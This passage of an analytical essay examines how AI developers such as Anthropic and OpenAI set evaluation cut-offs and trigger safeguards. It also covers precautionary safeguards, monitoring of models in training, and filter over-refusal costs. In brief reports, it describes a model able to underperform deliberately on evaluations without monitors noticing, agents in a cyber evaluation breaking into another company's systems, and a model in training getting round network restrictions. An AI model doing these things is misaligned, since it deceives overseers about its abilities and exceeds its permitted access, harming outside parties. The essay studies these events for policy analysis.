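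A larger trial would not have settled the matter, because a ratio of scores is not a ratio of successful attacks. All the participants made critical errors, so it may be that none of the plans would have worked and the true increase in success was zero, but someone with more than two days might have corrected the errors. Anthropic acknowledges that written plans are a much weaker proxy for real attacks, which also require materials, practical skill and persistence, but it chose similar cut-offs to be conservative.

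Other tests of Opus 4 pointed in different directions.

| Test | Cut-off set in advance | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| First virology task chain | Below 50% rules out, above 80% is positive | 83%, positive |
| Second virology task chain | The same | 72%, in between |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | Positive, like the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Biological weapons questions | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33, negative |
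| Questioning by specialists | None | More risk in some parts of the process, but critical errors |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 would both have crossed the threshold if one positive result were enough, because both beat the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, but neither would have crossed it if every test had to be positive. Anthropic's executives made the decision after considering all the evidence, so no fixed rule combined the cut-offs for each test into a cut-off for the model.

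### When models passed the tests

Six months later, Anthropic faced the same difficulty at a higher threshold, set at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged that the model had roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set for ruling out this capability. Because an easy test can only rule a capability out, reaching those scores shows only that Anthropic needed better evidence.

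Anthropic asked 18 employees who used the model heavily whether it could fully replace such a researcher. None thought it could, and Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic argued that the model could solve short, well-defined problems but would struggle to stay coherent and collaborate over several weeks.

These employees had seen the model do real work, which is an advantage over a benchmark. But their agreement doesn't show how accurate they were. If they all overlooked the same ability, asking 18 more people like them would not correct the mistake. They also worked for the company whose model they were assessing.

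Biology was also becoming harder to judge. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.5 helped participants much more than earlier models had, although their protocols still contained errors that made them unworkable. The next biological threshold concerned whether a model could help a second-tier state weapons programme become as successful as a first-tier one. Anthropic said it had only a limited understanding of such programmes, partly because it lacked access to the relevant information. It judged Opus 4.5 to be below the threshold, but less clearly than it would have liked. Anthropic didn't know exactly which abilities to test, so a harder test would not have solved this problem.

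In its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described its judgements about automated research as "more subjective than we would like". It again concluded that the model was below the threshold, but it no longer relied on this judgement alone. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, a report the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This makes it less harmful to miss a model that has crossed the threshold, because the developer does some of the extra safety work whatever the result.

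Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced its policy. The July 2026 version states that the company can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument for safety that outside reviewers can assess. One consequence, which thezvi complained about in November, is that no one could tell what score would have put Claude Mythos 5.2 over the next biological threshold.

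OpenAI still uses numerical cut-offs, such as the 80% mark for GPT-Rosalind-6, but they don't decide the outcome alone. It runs automated tests first. If a model scores below the indicative thresholds, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, may conclude that it is not dangerous. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or questioning by outside experts. OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision (positive predictive value) and high recall (sensitivity), but both are hard to measure without models confirmed to be dangerous.

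### Margins for growth between tests

A model can become more capable after a test, through further training or better tools. An early-warning cut-off is low enough that a model just below it should not become dangerous before the next test:

early-warning cut-off = dangerous score − (growth per month × months between tests) − guard band

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80%, scores rise by 3 points a month, and measurement error requires a guard band of 3 points. The cut-off should be 68% if the developer tests every three months and 59% if it tests every six months. A developer that needs four months to build safeguards should lower the cut-off by another 12 points, unless it is willing to pause while it builds them.

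The calculation fails if scores start rising faster. At 5 points a month, a model that scored 58% could reach 88% by the next test six months later, so the developer needs a cautious estimate of growth as well as an average one. A cautious estimate also produces more false positives, so the size of the margin depends, like the original cut-off, on how harmful a false positive is compared with a false negative.

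Anthropic's first policy included such a margin, called a "6x scaling buffer". In its October 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish this margin. It had relied on rough predictions instead, because its methods couldn't forecast capabilities confidently. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly.

The same review lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because a tight schedule could lead to rushed elicitation. In the example, the longer interval would lower the cut-off by 9 points, but it could still be worthwhile if rushed tests understated the model's ability by more than that.

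OpenAI allows time for safeguards by starting work on them once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. It also requires extreme caution with models it forecasts will reach the Critical level. For a model that sandbags, it suggests using a conservative upper bound on the score, which in effect adds a margin for hidden ability.

### Biased estimates and late detection

Bova and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how gaps in testing can delay a warning. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer's estimate is the highest level that any test has demonstrated. They assume that tests never overstate danger, so the estimate can only err by being too low.

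Testing can fail in two ways. The estimate may be biased, meaning that the developer believes the AI system is less dangerous than it is. Or detection may be late, so that the system crosses a threshold before the developer notices. If tests detect danger at a constant rate k per level, and the true level is y, then

average underestimate = (1 − e^(−ky)) / k

chance of having detected that the system crossed a threshold T = 1 − e^(−k(y − T))

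The table applies this to a threshold of 5 and a system that eventually reaches 10. The delay is how many levels past the threshold the system is when the developer notices.

| Testing effort | Average estimate when the true level is 5 | Chance of never noticing the crossing | Average delay if noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout (k = 2) | 4.5 | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| Weak throughout (k = 0.5) | 3.2 | 8% | 1.5 |
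| Weak up to level 6, then very weak (k = 0.1) | 3.2 | 41% | 1.3 |
| Very weak up to level 6, then strong | 1.1 | 0.03% | 1.4 |

The second and third rows have the same bias at the threshold, but the developer in the third is far more likely to miss the crossing altogether. Its average delay is shorter only because the average excludes missed crossings. The developer in the last row will almost certainly notice the crossing eventually, but its estimate is so low beforehand that it may have no safeguards ready.

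Anthropic's position after Opus 4.5 resembled the third row. Its tests had tracked progress up to about the threshold but could measure little beyond it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near current ability and tests of more severe dangers.

In the third row, the chance of never noticing the crossing falls from 41% to 25% when the threshold is lowered from 5 to 4, because the stronger tests have more room to detect it. The chance rises to 82% when the threshold is raised to 8, where testing is very weak. A developer that responds to a saturated test by raising the threshold therefore also needs new tests.

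The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that tests never overstate danger, so more testing can only help. With real tests, a developer that runs many of them and acts on any positive result will also get more false positives.

### Fixed and revisable cut-offs

The main reason to fix a cut-off in advance is that the person choosing it later may want a particular answer. Bova and colleagues warn that a developer facing a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive, then design new tests to justify the dismissal. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models, and the developer repeats it only after a positive result, releasing the model if the second result is negative. A dangerous model must then test positive twice to be caught, so if the two results are independent, the procedure catches only 64%.

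Outsiders can also check a model's results against a fixed cut-off. xAI's draft framework contained specific cyber thresholds, but the version it published in August 2025 did not. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds. xAI may have had good reasons to remove them, but without the draft nobody outside the company could have asked why it did.

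The argument for revising cut-offs is that some turn out to be wrong. Models have scored above the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, which had seemed a sensible limit, without other evidence that they were dangerous. If Anthropic had treated that average as binding, it would have had to put Sonnet 4 under the stronger safeguards because of one written test. A fixed cut-off can also become too lenient, for example when better tools let users get more from a model than testers did.

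Anthropic's experience can support either more flexible or stricter evaluation rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy defined capability levels and the safeguards required for each, and committed it to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had changed some of the specified test tasks, completed one round of evaluations three days late and left out some basic elicitation techniques. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better process for tracking compliance. Replacing a poor task with a better one is a good reason for flexibility, but leaving out basic elicitation is a good reason for stricter rules because it makes an evaluation more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

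Lallukka exceeded both the old growth hormone limits and the new ones, which suggests a way to combine the two. When a developer changes a cut-off, it could report a model's result under both the old and new versions and explain why it made the change. If the decision is the same under both, the revision matters little for that model. If the model passes under the new cut-off but would have been flagged under the old one, outsiders know which change to examine.

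### How specific the published rules are

Stelling and colleagues, then at SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A developer that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole framework | 34% | 33% | 20% |
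| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 21% |
| Thresholds described in words | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 10% |

Numerical thresholds were rare. Eight of the 12 developers scored 10% or less on this criterion, usually because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift counted. None scored more than 25% for having outsiders vet or contribute to its evaluation methods, and none committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic's high score for external audit covered only whether the company had followed its procedures. For example, an auditor could have confirmed that the company ran the planning trial without asking whether 2.8 was the right cut-off.

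The scores measure what developers wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. A framework could score well for stating a precise cut-off that is far too high. Choosing the criteria and weights takes judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. But the findings about missing numbers don't depend on the weights, and anyone can check them against the frameworks.

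Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, before the company rewrote it. Anthropic has since strengthened outside review. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, the power to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. These reviewers can examine the company's reasoning as well as its compliance. But because fewer cut-offs are fixed in advance, they have to decide how strong the evidence should be, and Anthropic acknowledges that people's standards may differ greatly.

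## How evaluation results trigger safeguards

After a developer evaluates a model, someone has to decide whether the evidence justifies safeguards, which ones, and how soon. In 2025 and 2026 the evidence was often inconclusive, and developers added safeguards to several models without having shown that the models were dangerous.

### From a test report to a decision

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, staff report the automated test results to the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on how the model could cause severe harm, what would prevent this, how well those measures work, and how much risk would remain. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or strengthening them. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision to accept or reject this advice, and a board committee oversees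 it. Because the leaders also run the business, they directly bear the consequences of a delay.

The threshold a model reaches determines when it needs safeguards. A model at the High level needs security controls while OpenAI develops it and protection against misuse before release. If it reaches High in cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against unauthorised actions by the model before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. A model at the Critical level needs all its safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Filters on a public product can't prevent harm from stolen weights or from the model during training.

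In November 2026, OpenAI described two safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to internal use and one before it moves from internal use to release. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model.

### Showing a danger or ruling it out

A developer can wait to add safeguards until it has shown that a model has reached a capability threshold (the proof rule), or it can add them unless it has ruled this out (the rule-out rule). Both rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear. When the evidence is unclear, only the rule-out rule requires added safeguards.

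Suppose a developer must be 95% sure to show or rule out a capability. Under the proof rule, it adds safeguards only if the probability of danger is above 95%. Under the rule-out rule, any probability above 5% is enough, because the developer is then less than 95% sure that the capability is absent. By the cost rule, the proof rule makes sense if a false positive is 19 times as bad as a miss, and the rule-out rule makes sense if the reverse is true.

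The choice of rule also affects a developer's incentive to test well. In the next table, which uses invented figures, a model is dangerous if its true score is above 50, and the developer needs 95% confidence to show or rule out danger. A small trial measures the score with a standard error of 10 points, and a large one with a standard error of 3.

| Model and trial | Chance of safeguards, proof rule | Chance of safeguards, rule-out rule |
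|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model (true score 60), small trial | 26% | 99.6% |
| Dangerous model, large trial | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| Safe model (true score 40), small trial | 0.4% | 74% |
| Safe model, large trial | Nearly 0% | 5% |

Under the proof rule, a developer that runs a small trial can probably release the dangerous model without safeguards. Under the rule-out rule, a small trial will probably leave the safe model with safeguards it doesn't need, so a developer that wants to avoid them has a reason to test well. The rule-out rule therefore shifts the burden of proof from outsiders, who under the proof rule have to show that the model is dangerous, to the developer, who has to show that it isn't.

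An earlier version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to release a model with baseline protections only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic confirmed that models it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below a threshold also needed the stronger protections. The rule therefore placed the burden of proof on showing that a model was below the threshold by some margin, so a model slightly below it would get the stronger protections too. But the policy did not define "sufficiently far" numerically, so Anthropic still had to judge how wide the margin should be.

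OpenAI uses a similar rule for alerts about its models' behaviour during training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to three teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. The strict rule is practical because a short pause does little harm and is easy to reverse.

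The rule-out rule needs a limit, since no test can exclude every imaginable danger. OpenAI's framework covers only models with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, so the company doesn't have to rule out that a simple chatbot could build weapons. The rule also requires low scores to be believable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the company's monitors noticing. The testers had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the finding doesn't show that it underperforms unprompted. But a low score from a model with this ability is weaker evidence that it is safe.

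### Precaution before proof, 2025 to early 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), before it had determined whether the model needed them. The result of the planning trial was too close to the cut-off to settle the question. Anthropic also wanted to develop and refine the protections before it needed them. That reason would have applied to a somewhat weaker model as well, so the decision is not strong evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous.

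The ASL-3 filters were meant to block only extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin. They used classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers as they happen. Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls around the weights. One limits how much data can leave its secure systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy out files as large as the weights. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

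OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had started preparing a month earlier, as its models approached the threshold, by strengthening safeguards and security and working with outside experts. Much of the work was already under way by the time it made the decision, which made it easier to be cautious.

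In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Again, the company had not confirmed the capability but could not rule it out. OpenAI does not appear to have published a test result that would lift the safeguards in either case.

### Astra, from suspicion to confirmation

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from its own tests and experts' assessments that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it made its announcement about the model the next day. It paused some work on Astra, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring it whenever it acted as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

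By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Astra was only part of the reason. OpenAI was also strengthening its isolation and monitoring after a July incident, not involving Astra, in which agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

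The evidence that confirmed the Critical level on 1 September was more direct than a benchmark score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known weaknesses into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown weaknesses. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

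These results counter the objection that Astra was only remembering answers. They don't quite match the threshold's wording, which refers to "many" hardened systems. The announcement described successes against a browser and an operating system, so OpenAI had to rely on its judgement that Astra could do the same against other systems. That judgement seems reasonable.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in a vetted-access programme. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitors provided further protection when it didn't refuse. OpenAI planned to widen access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration" between helping defenders and limiting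 misuse. It gave no figure for this, so outsiders can't tell how close the model is to wider release.

### Decisions in late 2026

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) as having reached CB-1, the lower of its two biological thresholds, but not CB-2. Treating CB-1 as reached determines which safeguards apply to help with known weapons, even if nobody proves that the model crossed it. Disagreement then shifts to CB-2, which concerns new weapons and is harder to test.

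OpenAI rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical in November. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI built it to find and exploit security flaws and gave it first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised security work. The other approved customers were to get access over the following weeks.

The most disputed result of the autumn was about how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described AI as making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which had access to the private version,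 calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A later METR estimate, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put progress at about twice its earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The estimate's range is too wide to establish or rule out a doubling. A developer that requires proof of a doubling before acting would therefore do nothing more, while one that acts unless a doubling is ruled out would act.

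Anthropic may have activated part of its safety policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) states that it has, but the article is a brief second-hand account of a *Financial Times* report. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* gives clearer details of a separate announcement in November. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on its successors. This waiting period applies whatever the model scores, so it does not require a threshold.

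### What precaution costs

A filter that blocks dangerous requests also blocks some harmless ones. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifiers on ordinary traffic and found that they refused an extra 0.38% of requests and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. At that rate, if one request in 100,000 came from an attacker, the filter would refuse about 380 harmless requests for each one it was meant to stop.

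OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

The results from GPT-6 Cyber suggest what defenders could lose if access to the model is restricted. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown weaknesses in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla began releasing fixes. They also used it to develop working attacks on 948 weaknesses in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. An attacker with the same model could have used such findings before anyone fixed the weaknesses, so the results support restricting access as well as widening it. They also don't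 measure how much restrictions would hinder defenders, which depends on what defenders would have found without the model.

The table gives delays and overheads published in 2026. The 11-day figure comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November policy statement.

| Measure | Size | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of models in training and use | About 20% of the computing needed to run the models it monitors | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results |
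| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks | The same |
| OpenAI's halt to training and testing its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training got round network restrictions |
| Anthropic's delay to its next training run | At least six weeks | No incident, according to its chief executive |

The 20% is a share of only the computing that OpenAI monitors. If that were half of the company's total computing, the overhead would add 10% to the total. The delays are also a poor estimate of how long a precautionary result would delay work, because security incidents caused much of the disruption. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that Astra was released some weeks late, partly because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and partly because the company took extra time over safety. No published figure separates the two causes.

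Safeguards also take staff from other work. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Much of their work will protect later models even if the model turns out to be harmless.

### Whether anyone has lifted a safeguard

No developer appears to have removed precautionary safeguards after showing that a model was below a threshold. Anthropic reserved the right to do this for Opus 4, but there is no sign that it did. In Astra's case, further testing confirmed the suspected capability within a month.

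Developers have eased some restrictions for other reasons. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. It opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to all its Daybreak Red customers on the day it released the more capable GPT-6 Cyber to a few of them. OpenAI didn't claim in either case that the older model was less dangerous than it had thought.

To lift a safeguard, a developer needs the evidence it lacked when it imposed the safeguard. To lift the safeguards on Opus 4, Anthropic would have needed tests that could rule out a capability its earlier tests could not, for a model that its newer models would soon replace. Few companies would pay for such a study. OpenAI also expects to reuse many safeguards from one model to the next, so removing them from a single model would save little.

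A precaution that nobody expects to lift imposes a greater burden than a temporary one. The earlier calculation that favoured provisional safeguards during a study assumed that the developer would remove them if the study cleared the model. If the developer would keep them anyway, the study has no value for that decision, and the developer should count the burden of the safeguards over the model's whole life. The safeguards may still be worthwhile, but calling them provisional would understate the burden of a false positive.

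### Developers as judges of their own results

Critics object that developers write the thresholds, interpret the results and change the rules when they become inconvenient. Anthropic, for example, clarified the definition of its AI research threshold in April 2026, after readers found the wording unclear, and stated that this did not significantly change the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then records updated versions of this threshold and the one for new biological and chemical weapons by August. The changes may have been improvements, but they came while the company's models were approaching the thresholds.

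One reply is that outsiders know too little to make these decisions, and that waiting for them would be slow. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra in less than a day, and it restricted a valuable product without anyone forcing it to. This is some evidence that a developer can act against its commercial interest. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face, which weakens the evidence, and nobody knows how it would have handled the same result without that scrutiny.

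Outside review can help even when the developer keeps the final decision. METR published its disagreement with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, but readers can't fully check its reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. That is a fair reason to keep some of them private, but it doesn't explain why the public version of the August report should have sounded more certain than the private one.

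Developers have also redefined safeguards shortly before having to apply them. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal the weights. When it activated the standard, Anthropic listed protection against such insiders among the things it still had to improve. Few companies can stop a determined insider, so the old standard may have been unrealistic. But because of the timing, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic corrected a mistake or lowered a requirement it was about to miss.

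OpenAI had a related problem with Astra. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, 11 days after it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, it was still planning the update. It continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. The framework called for extra safeguards on a model forecast to reach the Critical level, but it was unclear whether the halt also applied to such a model. OpenAI then published one post that both described the safeguards needed at the Critical level and concluded that Astra had them.

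Nobody could have specified detailed safeguards for Astra's abilities before seeing them, but OpenAI could have published the standard before its judgement of Astra. That would have given outsiders time to object.

### Competition and the dropped pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards weren't ready in time. Semafor reports that one executive thought it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument can be set out in steps:

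1. If one developer pauses, its rivals will carry on.
2. Some of those rivals have weaker safeguards.
3. The pause would therefore give the less careful developers more influence over how AI develops.
4. This could do more harm than the pause prevents.
5. So a developer shouldn't promise to pause alone.

Premise 2 is less convincing when the nearest rival is about as careful as the developer. The argument also leaves out the pledge's effects before anyone had to keep it. Anthropic credits its earlier policy with spurring the company to build safeguards faster, and had hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies. A pledge motivates a company much less if the company can drop it when it becomes burdensome. But a pledge so strict that a company will break it rather than fall behind doesn't protect anyone.

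Later events give some support to both sides. OpenAI paused training in August although its rivals didn't, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. By November, Anthropic had delayed its next training run, though no pledge required it to. Companies can evidently slow down voluntarily, but outsiders can't predict when they will.

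Under the cost rule, competition can raise the cut-off for adding safeguards. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, so the developer adds safeguards when the probability of danger exceeds 1%. If rivals would win customers during the resulting delay, a false positive might be ten times as bad for the developer, which would raise the cut-off to 9%. If half of all attackers could also switch to a rival's unprotected model, the safeguards would prevent only half as much harm, and the cut-off would rise to 17%.

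Most of that increase reflects the developer's own interests. When customers move to a rival, the developer loses what the rival gains, and the customers still get their model. If this transfer is left out, competition raises the figure only from 1% to 2%, and that rise comes from attackers being able to use another model instead. The exception is when the rival is less careful and uses its lead to build more dangerous models.

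OpenAI's framework allows for the second effect. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own, but only if it rigorously confirms the facts, judges that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and announces the change. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's. These conditions prevent competition from eliminating safeguards entirely, though two companies that kept adjusting to each other could still weaken theirs somewhat.

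A rule that applies to everyone removes much of the commercial penalty for caution. Mathur reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general halt to AI development but proposes laws requiring risk assessment, testing and limits on its pace. Regulators, rather than developers, would have the final decision and could block a release or training run they considered too risky, but they would still have to choose between the proof rule and the rule-out rule.

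### What California and the EU require

Existing law lets developers choose their own thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess the capability thresholds for catastrophic risk. They can change a threshold shortly before a release, but if this materially changes the framework, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

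The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin for uncertainty. This is closer to the rule-out rule, although the signatory chooses the size of the margin. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May 2026 explaining how its practices meet both sets of rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for its decisions.
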